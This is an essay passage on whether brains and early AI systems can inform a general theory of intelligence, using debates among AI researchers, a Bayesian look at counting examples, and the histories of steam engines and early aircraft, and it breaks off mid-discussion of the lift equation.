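# Whether brains and early AI systems are useful evidence for a general theory of intelligence

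## What a theory of intelligence could learn from existing examples

A general theory of intelligence would explain what makes any system good at learning and reaching goals, whatever it is made of. Nobody has such a theory, but researchers do have a small number of working examples: the brains of humans and other animals, and the AI programs engineers have built since the 1950s, including today's neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths a training procedure adjusts). None of these came from a general theory. Brains evolved by natural selection, which keeps whatever happens to work, and engineers arrived at most of their programs by tinkering. Even the newest AI systems are early in this sense, because engineers got them working before anyone could fully explain why they work.

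Researchers disagree about whether brains and early AI systems are evidence about intelligence in general. The argument for using them is that there is little reason to accept a theory that fits no known intelligent system. The argument against is that a working system has many features besides the ones that make it work. Some features of the human brain exist because neurons are slow or because humans descend from fish, and nobody can tell by inspection which features every intelligent system would need.

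How much a theory of intelligence can learn from existing examples depends partly on whether intelligence has simple general principles, which is disputed. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from such principles, as in physics, or are necessarily "a conglomerate of special case solutions". They asked because the answer constrains forecasts of how AI will develop. If simple principles exist, patient study of a brain might reveal them despite all its incidental detail, but if intelligence is a conglomerate, what we learn from one example will mostly apply only to that example.

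The dispute also affects how some researchers spend their time. Much of the work in agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, involves no experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended this practice on the grounds that nobody can experiment on very powerful agents, because they don't exist yet. He also argued that the field needs to understand the information it already has and doesn't need more data. His model is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. An anonymous commenter replied that Altair can test his ideas on humans and current AI models, and that a theory with no bearing on either deserves little trust about future machines. Altair answered that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality but has no theory yet with claims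 strong enough to test.

Turing also started from an example, though, since he modelled his abstract machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Another commenter on Altair's essay, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agents might turn out to be more like the subject matter of biology, where theory often comes after an observed regularity. His example was Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as its body mass to the power of three-quarters. Biologists had measured that pattern decades before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry resources around a body.

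### Marr's three levels

Part of the confusion arises because "explain" can mean several things. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished them in his posthumous 1982 book *Vision*, using a cash register as one of his examples.

The top level describes the problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. We can explain why a cash register adds without knowing how it works inside. Addition has the properties people want in a bill: the order of the goods doesn't change the total, buying nothing costs nothing, and splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately costs the same as paying for them together.

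The next level down is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing numbers and a routine for working on them. For example, numbers can be written as decimal digits and added from the right, with a carry. Roman numerals would need a different routine but produce the same totals. The lowest level is the physical parts that run the routine, such as toothed wheels, transistors, or a child's brain and a pencil.

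A general theory of intelligence has to hold whatever parts a system is made of, so it belongs mainly at the level of the problem, where it defines what learning and reaching goals are and what counts as doing them well. It also has to cover part of the level of procedures, because every real system has limited time and memory, and a theory that ignores those limits describes a machine that nobody can build.

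A neuroscientist can record from neurons, an engineer can print out a network's connection strengths, and both can watch what the system does. They have to infer the procedure it follows. The problem it solves is even harder to identify, because nobody wrote a specification for the brain. One could describe the brain's problem as leaving descendants, predicting sensory input, or collecting reward, and each description suggests a different theory. A discovery at one level, from hardware to procedure to problem, also does not automatically apply to the next. For example, two cash registers can produce identical totals using different routines, and learning how a mechanical register's toothed wheels work does not by itself explain addition.

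### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, started a long argument in 2018 about how exact a theory at the problem level could be. He contrasted two scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is, roughly, the number of descendants that an organism will leave on average. Biology makes little sense without the concept, yet no biologist can write down a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because the equation would need the whole body, all the genes and the surroundings as inputs.

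Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold this view also tend to find related ideas natural, such as the idea that there is one ideal theory of how to make decisions, or that a given body of evidence warrants exactly one degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo was sceptical of realism about rationality, but said he was explaining his position more than justifying it.

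Ngo's main reason for doubting that intelligence has a tidy formula came from the existing examples. Intelligence in humans and animals is messy, as are the concepts people reason with and neural networks, the closest replica of intelligence so far. Unlike a mathematical proof, most human thinking consists of linking vague concepts and noticing useful patterns, and nobody knows how to put that into formulas. Ngo conceded that human minds cope with many domains they didn't evolve to handle, which hints at something general underneath. But he pointed out that an animal can also thrive in surroundings that are new to its species, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a tidy formula.

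Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on agents, accepted the comparison with fitness but thought little followed from it. Biologists saw a great variety of messy organisms with striking similarities and needed a theory of evolution to explain those similarities. The messiness of fitness did not make that theory less valuable. In Demski's view, people who study minds are in the same position and should want an equivalent theory.

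Evolutionary theory even contains exact equations that take fitness as an input. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, mentioned the Price equation in the same discussion. In its simplest form, for a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, it reads:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half the beetles in a population are 10 mm long and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 12 mm long and leave three. The average length goes from 11 mm to 11.5 mm in a generation. The equation gives the same increase of 0.5 mm, since the covariance is 1 and the average fitness is 2. It is as exact as *p* = *mv*, but it doesn't explain why longer beetles have more offspring, which researchers can only learn by studying beetles. A theory of intelligence might well have the same form, with exact relations between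 quantities that researchers can only get by measuring particular systems. In that case, the choice between treating intelligence like momentum and treating it like fitness is less sharp than it first appears.

A critic in the exchange doubted that a theory of this sort would be much use. The critic argued that engineers can build many layers on a precise idea such as the logic gate, until they have a search engine, but that an imprecise idea supports perhaps one. For example, a researcher who wants to know how an antidepressant works would learn more by giving it to an animal and watching than by studying reproductive fitness. Demski answered with kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives, which biologists built on top of fitness. That is a fair example of a second layer, though a search engine has many more.

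Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, disputed the argument that a theory of intelligence must be messy because brains are. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but geologists can hope for a fairly simple theory of which shapes continents can take, because that theory is about planets in general and Africa is one arbitrary case. Human and animal brains are likewise arbitrary points in a large space of possible minds, and a theory of the whole space may be simple even if every point in it is messy. She pictured the theory as the ground floor of a tower, containing only the limits that hold on any kind of computer. Each floor above adds something more particular (a type of machine, then the hardware, the senses, the surroundings) and more mess, with brains near the top.

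Another participant objected that good algorithms for intelligence may never be simple, and compared them to algorithms for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians have found methods that take about *n*^2.8 and then about *n*^2.4 steps, each more complicated than the last. Kosoy replied that even then there would be a theory to find, which would define intelligence and predict how performance depends on program length and available computing time. The theory would describe the best program only in terms of the resources it must use.

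Ngo feared that a general theory of intelligence would be true but too abstract to be useful, such as "agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments". Kosoy's best counterexample was cryptography, which must have looked hopelessly messy in the 1960s. Today, cryptographers can reduce the security of many different protocols to a few well-studied conjectures. This precedent is encouraging for people who want to design intelligent machines, but less so for people who want to learn from existing examples of intelligence. Cryptographers can choose protocols that suit their proofs, but the brain wasn't chosen that way, so a theory could succeed completely as a guide to design and still explain rather little about humans.

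By 2020 Ngo thought his original contrast had conflated understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. Physicists, for example, knew the relation between voltage, current and resistance (*V* = *IR*) well before anyone knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons. The first kind of knowledge is enough for a lot of practical work, but puzzling cases eventually require the second. Ngo now read the MIRI researchers as looking for the nature of intelligence, but he objected to their studying the limiting case of a perfect reasoner, because he doubted that "perfect intelligence" makes any more sense than "perfect fitness". He argued that studying how intelligence functions in existing examples is a better way to discover its nature. Demski thought this was unfair to work such as logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can gradually improve its beliefs about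 mathematics within finite computing time, though he granted that the approach begins with an ideal and tries to make it more realistic.

Ngo's view has since changed considerably. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, he compared intelligence to energy, information and computation, all of which were useful ideas before they had precise definitions. In a 2025 comment under Altair's essay, he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He did not rebut his old argument about messiness in that comment, so the argument still needs an answer.

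### Whether there is one thing to explain

All of this assumes that "intelligence" refers to something a theory could be about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that it refers to a single thing. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. Someone could invent a formula that combines scores on different tasks into a single number, such as 3.56, but an equally plausible formula could give a very different result.

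The evidence from brains and early AI systems comes from their variety. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Current AI systems combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no human shows. A high IQ score may indicate a broader set of abilities in a person, but it doesn't guarantee them in a language model. Humans aren't a neutral standard, since our plans fail almost everywhere in the universe outside a thin layer of one planet, and we can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation.

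Legg and Hutter also worried about the human standard in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper whose formal definition of intelligence is closely tied to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power. They noted that people once considered memory and mental arithmetic hallmarks of human intelligence, but both turned out to be trivial for a machine. Even in chess, machines succeeded largely through brute-force search. Psychologists with only humans to study could not have discovered this. Legg and Hutter concluded that one has to "step back from the specifics of particular systems". Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't share this conclusion about method, because they doubt that stepping back would lead to any neutral weighting.

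*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more modest answer, that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play any other board game. The methods behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were more general because they also led to record-breaking chess and excellent play on Atari video games, although they could not have fetched a carton of milk. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how much a system can learn over how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual errands, but Beth can get anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a mature formal theory of the difference.

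The two positions are closer than they sound. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure, and deny only that all systems can be ranked on one scale. Ngo made a similar point to Filan by comparing intelligence to size. One thing can be taller than another but weigh less, and it still makes sense to say that some machines are bigger than people. So a theory of intelligence doesn't have to rank systems. It might instead explain why Beth's kind of learning transfers to new tasks and Alice's doesn't. The philosophers' argument is a more serious problem for generalizing from examples. If abilities vary as independently as they claim, researchers can't assume that a finding about how one system does one task holds for intelligence in general, and the use of examples tends to rely on that assumption.

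### Counting examples as evidence

To see how much evidence one example can provide, suppose a theory implies that any intelligent system will have a certain feature with probability 0.9. Under the rival hypothesis, the feature is a historical accident, one of several ways of doing things, and a system has it with probability 0.3. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. An investigator examines one brain and finds the feature. This observation is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 times as probable if the theory is true as it is if the rival is true, a figure called the likelihood ratio. For someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the theory now has a probability of 75%.

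If a second, independent system also has the feature, the two likelihood ratios of 3 multiply to give 9. But a copy of the first system was bound to have the feature under either hypothesis, so its ratio is 1 and the total stays at 3.

| What the investigator finds | Probability if the theory is true | Probability if it is accident | Likelihood ratio | Theory's probability, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
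| One example with the feature | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Two independent examples with it | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |
| Two examples with it, the second a copy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Two examples with it, and a 50% chance that the second is a copy | 0.855 | 0.195 | about 4.4 | 81% |
| Two independent examples, the first with it and the second without | 0.09 | 0.21 | about 0.43 | 30% |

In the last row, a single independent system that lacks the feature more than cancels the support from one that has it, because the theory's claim is so strong. Looking for exceptions is therefore worthwhile.

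The strength of this evidence depends on whether the examples are independent, meaning that the features they share were neither copied from one to the other nor inherited from a common source. Convergence, the appearance of the same feature in independent examples, is the most valuable evidence that examples can provide, but it is scarce. Humans and mice have a common ancestor, and the pioneers of neural networks borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if a model shares a habit of thought with people, copying is the first explanation to consider. Most real comparisons are like the fourth row of the table, where the chance of copying is unknown and the accuracy of the calculation depends on the investigator's guess about it.

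Systems can also converge at one of Marr's levels but not at another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, networks that label pictures much as people would. An engineer can make such a network mislabel a picture by altering the picture in ways that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicate that the network is responding consistently to features of the image that people don't see. So the network and people reach similar labels by different procedures. The two philosophers compare this to flight, which evolved in separate lineages with a different sort of wing each time. Anyone who reports a convergence therefore has to say whether the systems converged on the problem they solve or on how they solve it.

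The figure of 0.3 for accident is also questionable. An investigator who compares two systems on a hundred features will find some matches whichever hypothesis is true, and a match picked out afterwards is much weaker evidence than one a theory predicted. There may be a third explanation. Two systems that both have to find their way around a room might share a feature because navigation requires it, which would support a theory of navigation but not a general theory of intelligence.

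Ngo's argument from messiness looks rather weak by this standard, at least for brains. Natural selection would almost certainly have produced messy brains whether or not a simple theory of intelligence exists. If the probability of messy brains is 0.95 with such a theory and 0.99 without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, so observing them should barely change anyone's view. Messy artificial systems are somewhat stronger evidence, because engineers spent decades looking for neat principles and would have used any they found. Their failure is some evidence that no such principles exist, or that they are very hard to find.

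## Steam engines and the theory of heat

People who hope to learn a general theory from crude machines usually cite the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built one that pumped water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt made the engine far more fuel-efficient in the 1760s. Nobody had a general theory of what such engines could do until Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published one in 1824. In the early 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) reworked Carnot's theory into thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. By 2026 some researchers were claiming that deep learning is repeating this history.

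Useful steam engines existed a century before there was an exact theory of heat, which is encouraging for anyone who studies brains or neural networks. It is harder to say how much Carnot learned from the engines.

### Newcomen's engine and Watt's condenser

In Newcomen's engine, steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and then a jet of cold water condensed the steam. Water takes up far less room than steam, so this left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. The jet also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam condensed on the cold metal and was wasted.

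Engineers improved this design considerably just by measuring carefully. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes an engine that John Smeaton designed for the Wheal Busy mine in Cornwall in 1775. It replaced two engines that together had produced 60 horsepower. The new engine produced 72 and burned roughly 60% as much coal, so each ton of coal did about twice as much work. Steam engines still had few uses besides pumping out mines, and they were expensive to run anywhere except beside a coal mine.

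Watt, who made instruments at the University of Glasgow, found a way to keep the cylinder hot. His engine releases the steam into a second vessel, the separate condenser, which stays cold, so the cylinder no longer has to be reheated at every stroke. Commonly quoted estimates are that Newcomen's early engines turned about 0.5% of the heat in their coal into work, and Watt's turned 2 or 3%.

### How Carnot found a limit for every heat engine

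Carnot began *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* by attributing winds, rain, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions to heat, as well as the motion of steam engines. He wanted principles that would hold for any imaginable heat engine, whatever substance pushed the piston. So he left out the valves, the leaks, the friction and even the steam. His simplified engine had only a hot body, a cold body, and some substance that takes heat from the hot body, gives heat to the cold one and does work on the way.

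Like many French physicists of his time, Carnot wrongly took heat to be caloric, a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. He supposed that caloric drives an engine by falling from a high temperature to a low one, much as water turns a wheel by falling from a higher level to a lower one, with all of the water still there at the bottom. His father, Lazare Carnot, had written a general theory of machines, which held that water should enter a machine without a splash and leave it with no remaining speed. The historians Gillispie and Pisano have both studied the family connection, and Gillispie reads the son's analysis as the father's science of machines applied to heat engines.

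The analogy told Carnot what to avoid. If heat passes straight from a hot body to a cold one, it has fallen without doing any work, like water that spills past the wheel. The best possible engine would never let bodies at noticeably different temperatures touch. Carnot imagined a cycle that meets this condition, here with a gas in a cylinder:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands slowly, pushing the piston and drawing in heat, but stays at the hot body's temperature.
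2. The gas, now insulated, goes on expanding until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston slowly compresses it, and it gives up heat at that temperature.
4. The gas, insulated again, heats up under further compression until it is back where it started.

Each step needs only a tiny difference in temperature or pressure, so reversing these differences would run the whole cycle backwards. The machine would then use work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

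Suppose that 100 units of heat fall through this reversible engine and yield 10 units of work (the numbers are invented), and that a better engine gets 12 units from the same fall. The better engine could use 10 of its 12 units to run the reversible engine backwards, which would return all of the heat to the hot body and leave 2 units of work over. The pair could repeat this forever, producing work from nothing. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so the better engine can't exist.

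The same argument applies to two reversible engines that use different substances. If one were more efficient, it could drive the other backwards and still have work left over. So all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or alcohol vapour, and no engine working between those temperatures can be more efficient.

The ideal engine in this proof is reversible, and as Norton pointed out in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (2022), the idea of a reversible process contradicts itself, because it requires both change and a perfect balance in which nothing changes. Real engines can only get close to it, by running very slowly. Ngo's complaint about theories of a perfect reasoner was that "perfect intelligence" may not make sense. Strictly speaking, Carnot's perfect engine doesn't make sense either,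 and it was still the most useful idea in his book. But Carnot could say exactly what his engine was perfect at, which was getting work out of a given amount of heat. Researchers still disagree about what the corresponding quantity would be for a reasoner.

### Repairing the proof

In the 1840s James Joule, an English brewer and physicist, showed by experiment that work turns into heat at a fixed rate. An engine therefore uses up some of its heat, which would be impossible if heat were a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. John Lienhard's *Mysterious Heat*, an episode of a University of Houston radio series about machines, explains that Carnot thought as much heat left an engine as entered it. This mistake would have been hard to notice with the engines of his day, because if an engine turns 3% of its heat into work, the other 97% still comes out.

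Joule's discovery invalidates Carnot's proof. With the same numbers, the better engine now takes 100 units of heat from the hot body, turns 12 into work and passes 88 to the cold body. The reversible engine, running backwards, takes 90 units from the cold body, adds 10 units of work and returns 100 to the hot body. The hot body ends up as it began, while the cold body has lost 2 units of heat, which have become 2 units of work. Energy is conserved, so the ordinary ban on perpetual motion no longer rules out this result.

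Clausius and Kelvin saw that the proof needed another premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. Clausius's version was that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes too. Kelvin's was, roughly, that no engine can run just by cooling the coldest thing around it. If one could, a ship could cross the Atlantic on the heat of the seawater. Each version implies the other, and either one restores Carnot's conclusion.

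Carnot knew that the limit depended only on the two temperatures, but he didn't know how. The modern formula uses temperatures in kelvins, which start from absolute zero:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*cold ÷ *T*hot

For a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 313 K (40 °C), the limit is 1 − 313 ÷ 373, or about 16%. Watt's 2 or 3% was well below this, though the comparison is rough because his figure includes heat lost up the chimney before reaching the steam. The formula also shows that engineers can raise the limit by making the boiler hotter. With a boiler at 473 K and the same condenser, the limit is about 34%, whatever the engine's design.

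Carnot reached the right conclusion from a wrong theory, but he wasn't guessing blindly. His father's theory had narrowed the search, and the part of the analogy he relied on most was sound. An engine does waste a chance to do work whenever it lets heat flow to a lower temperature without doing any. Carnot needed the false part, that all of the heat reaches the lower temperature, only for the last step of the proof. If he had simply been lucky, studying his methods would teach us little, because when a thousand people each try an idea that has a one in a thousand chance of being right, about one of them will succeed.

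### Whether useful engines had to wait for theory

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this history while discussing how much new conceptual work it would take to invent advanced nanotechnology. Ngo compared the problem to building cars, which have thousands of parts that each do one thing. He said some deep principles govern engines, but people hadn't really needed them to build the early versions. Yudkowsky replied that this was not historically true. He thought nobody could make steam engines work well without first learning to measure heat and how it moves, and said "it didn't happen until the math was there". Ngo found this interesting and did not contest it.

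A steam engine could be built without a theory of heat. Newcomen's engine was working about half a century before anyone had a quantitative theory of heat, and Carnot's theory came more than half a century after Watt's condenser. If Yudkowsky meant thermodynamics by "the math", he had the order backwards. His claim is more plausible if he meant Watt's engine and the work of Joseph Black, the Scottish chemist who discovered latent heat.

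Latent heat is the heat that water absorbs when it boils, without getting any hotter, and that steam gives back when it condenses. The steam from one pound of water can bring about six pounds of cold water to the boil. Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, credited the thermometer with giving people a clearer idea of how heat is distributed among different bodies. Black knew Watt well at Glasgow, and a popular story is that Black's science led to Watt's engine. *Cosmos' Joseph Black, teacher of genius* gives a version in which Watt was puzzled that condensing steam took so much cooling, Black realised that latent heat was the answer, and better engines resulted. An account of Watt's life on Grace's Guide, a website on British industrial history, says only that conversations with Black probably prompted Watt's experiments.

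Watt himself wrote that the theory of latent heat "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine", in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, a letter that a journal published after his death. Before he understood latent heat, he had measured how much water a pound of coal would evaporate, how much more room steam takes up than water, and how much steam a small Newcomen engine used at each stroke. He had also measured the cold water needed to condense that steam, and couldn't understand how so little steam heated so much water. He asked Black, who explained latent heat. Watt found the theory useful for working out how much cold water to inject.

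According to Watt, his improvements came from two simpler facts. Steam condenses when it touches something cold, and in a vacuum water boils at temperatures below 100 °F (about 38 °C). In a warmer cylinder, the water left inside boils and spoils the vacuum. Newcomen's cylinder therefore had to be cold to produce a good vacuum, but a cold cylinder wasted steam from the next charge by condensing it. Watt's separate condenser let the steam condense in a cold vessel while the cylinder stayed hot.

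Watt was defending his reputation, so he is not a neutral witness, but the evidence against his account is rather weak. Much of the story comes from John Robison, who edited Black's lectures and said that Watt had attended two courses of them. Watt answered that he had never attended any, and that Robison had been out of Scotland for four years at the time. Black's own statements conflict. He said in a lecture that his discovery had suggested the improvement to Watt, but Watt quoted a letter from 1783 in which Black urged him to assert his "sole right to the honour" of it. Lienhard, in another episode of the University of Houston series, also rejects the popular story and says that Watt encountered latent heat in his own experiments before Black explained it to him.

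Ngo was right about early engines, and Yudkowsky was right that Watt needed numbers. But Watt needed only measurements of a particular machine and a few known facts about steam, which fall far short of the deep principles Ngo had mentioned. Smeaton achieved a twofold improvement with even less.

### What makes a deep theory trustworthy

In an earlier conversation in the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about how to tell whether a theory is deep. Their example was expected utility theory, which describes an agent as choosing based on how much it wants each possible outcome and how likely that outcome is. Yudkowsky thinks this describes something that any powerful intelligence will do. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

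Yudkowsky said the theory had made few new predictions, because people had already made its obvious ones by common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. This impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, but he thought evolutionary psychology still deserved credit, because without it we would have no reason to expect organisms to prefer sex to rolling down hills. He also offered the Apollo programme as evidence. Evolution shaped humans to get by on the savanna, and they went to the moon, so whatever they had learned to do was very general. He said there are only two major data points for general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both do. In his view, a person can either reason carefully from those two, or claim to be too humble to do so and then rely on some other theory without admitting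 it.

The theory had predicted nothing new about either of its two data points, and Ngo thought having so few made this worse. People easily overrate a theory that fits facts they already know, and he thought testing predictions was about the only reliable protection against this. Deep theories also tend to be useful in unexpected places. When Yudkowsky asked what the notion of probability had ever predicted, Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent chance events tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, which he considered too easy.

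The history of heat gives some support to Ngo. According to Strevens's *The Knowledge Machine*, physicists had by 1830 used the caloric theory to calculate the speed of sound in air, to find a formula for how fast heat flows along a metal rod, and to explain the efficiency of engines. The numbers and formulas mostly survived, but the theory's central claim, that heat is a fluid, was false. Anyone who had trusted the whole theory because it explained so much would have been wrong about what heat is.

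Carnot's principle, however, passed the kind of test that Ngo wanted. In 1849 Kelvin's brother, James Thomson, noticed that water expands as it freezes and can lift a weight as it expands. If water always froze at 0 °C, an engine could get work this way without any fall in temperature, which Carnot's principle forbids. So pressure must lower the freezing point. Nobody had observed this effect, and nothing about a pumping engine would suggest it, but Kelvin soon measured it and found that it was about as large as predicted.

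Yudkowsky did not claim that his own theory had the predictive support that thermodynamics has. He told Ngo that if they were arguing about thermodynamics, he would say that the other person had designed a perpetual motion machine and that it couldn't work. Without a theory that had made detailed, correct predictions, he would settle for saying how things looked to him and watching for surprises. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky didn't treat the lack of such predictions as much of a warning.

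A commenter on the exchange, dxu, gave a different reason for confidence. Physicists can now derive the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time, and can trace the second law to the very orderly state in which the universe began. dxu argued that people who understand these connections can't coherently imagine a world like ours without thermodynamics, so they no longer need a list of predictions to believe in it. Ngo replied that theories this general are usually flexible enough to "predict" most outcomes. Somebody who thinks advanced AI is the next stage of capitalism, for example, can fit almost any future to that idea. I don't dispute the physics in dxu's argument, but physicists found these derivations after thermodynamics was already well established.

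 Carnot had nothing of the sort in 1824, and neither does anyone who proposes a theory of intelligence today.

### What Carnot could and couldn't learn from engines

Carnot had a quantity to think about when he studied engines. Mine owners paid for coal, so engineers recorded how much water an engine could raise for each bushel it burned, and anyone could compare two engines by this figure. Intelligence has no agreed measure of this kind, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it could have one.

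Smeaton had doubled the work from a ton of coal and Watt had improved on that, but nobody knew whether there was a limit to further improvement. Failed machines mattered too, because Carnot's proof assumes that perpetual motion is impossible. By 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences had seen so many such designs fail that it refused to examine any more.

The engines ran so far below the limit that a chart of their performance would have shown only steady improvement. No engine was reversible, so Carnot had to invent the idea of a reversible one. Looking at an engine could also mislead people about heat. Lienhard, drawing on the historian Richard Hills, writes that a visitor to an early engine would have noticed a moving piston, a rocking beam and flowing steam, with the fire out of sight. Most of the early builders had worked on water wheels, and the new machine looked like another device driven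 by pressure and flow.

The engines were also not independent examples. Watt's was a modification of Newcomen's, and nearly all the engines in use ran on steam. Someone who surveyed them carefully in 1800 might well have concluded that a heat engine needs steam.

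## Birds and the first aircraft

People who wanted to fly could watch birds. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew the first powered aeroplane that a pilot could control. People who argue about AI often cite this history, because a brain is to an intelligent machine roughly what a bird is to an aircraft. Some cite it as a warning against copying nature, and others as a sign that AI is easier to build than the brain suggests.

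Passenger aircraft fly with fixed wings or rotors, but a survey of flying animals would have misled an inventor into thinking that flight requires flapping. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and they all flapped their wings, which is strong evidence if they are counted as four independent examples. However, all four shared a limit on what bodies can do. Animals can't easily grow a propeller, because blood vessels and nerves can't cross a joint that spins freely. An investigator who didn't think of that limit could have mistaken it for a law of flight.

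### Lift without flapping

A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. George Cayley, an English landowner, realised that a machine could use separate parts for these two jobs. In 1799 he engraved a design on a silver disc, with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for propulsion. He noticed that large birds can skim along for some time without moving their wings, so a wing can support a weight without flapping. In a paper published in 1809 and 1810, he reduced the problem to making a surface support a weight by applying power against the resistance of the air. In Marr's terms, he moved from the bird's procedure to the problem it solves, which has solutions other than flapping.

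The German engineer Otto Lilienthal tested arched plates on a whirling arm and in the wind because birds' wings are arched from front to back. He found that an arched plate lifted much more than a flat one of the same size, and published the results in 1889 in a book on bird flight. Wilbur Wright, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers in Chicago, credited Lilienthal with discovering an important reason for this. Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to it, and so partly backwards, but the push on an arched plate can lean further forwards, which gives more lift and less resistance.

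Lilienthal also made about 2,000 glides from hills, keeping his balance by shifting his body, until a fall killed him in 1896. The Wrights worked out that in five years he had spent only about five hours in the air.

### What the Wrights took from buzzards

Wilbur thought balance was the last serious obstacle to flight. He told his audience in Chicago that engineers could already build wings and engines good enough to carry a person. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could balance or steer it.

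Watching birds had made this problem easy to overlook. If you drop a sheet of paper flat, it soon turns over and darts about, and a bird has to control the same erratic motion. Birds do this so well that people watching them notice only the flapping. Wilbur said that people appreciate the skill only when they try to imitate it.

Birds suggested to Wilbur Wright a way to keep an aircraft level, once he knew what to look for. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to an engineer who had built gliders, he described buzzards that a gust had partly overturned. He believed they levelled themselves by twisting one wing tip up and the other down. The Wrights' glider had two wings, one above the other, braced so that the pilot could twist them together, much as one can twist a long cardboard box with open ends. This twisting, which engineers call wing warping, made one side meet the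 air at a steeper angle and lift more than the other.

Lilienthal balanced by shifting his weight, which didn't suit large machines. Gusts push harder on bigger wings, but a pilot can move only his own weight, and only a short distance. Orville and Wilbur Wright explained in *The Early History of the Airplane* that with wing warping, the correcting force also grows with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind.

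It isn't clear how much buzzards contributed to the idea of wing warping. *The Wrights*, a page from the Library of Congress, traces the idea to a moment when Wilbur absent-mindedly twisted a box that had held a bicycle tube. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, a letter from a later quarrel, Chanute claimed that others had proposed and tried warping before the Wrights. In a 1941 letter, Orville compared learning to fly from a bird with learning magic from a magician, because an observer sees what matters only after he knows the trick. Still, the brothers kept watching birds. In a letter to Chanute, Wilbur guessed that at least a hundred buzzards, eagles, ospreys and hawks lived within half a mile of their camp at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and he used them to settle disputed points about soaring.

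In free flight, the wing at the steeper angle also met more resistance, so it slowed down and sank, and the glider turned the wrong way. Birds were no help in solving this problem. The Wrights fixed it by adding a movable vertical rudder, which no bird has, and coordinating it with the wing warping.

### Why the 1901 glider lifted so little

Engineers of the time calculated lift with this equation:

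*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the area of the wings in square feet, and *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour. The constant *k* is the force in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing squarely into a wind of one mile per hour. *C* is the wing's lift divided by the force the same wind would exert on a flat plate of the same area facing it squarely. *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle.

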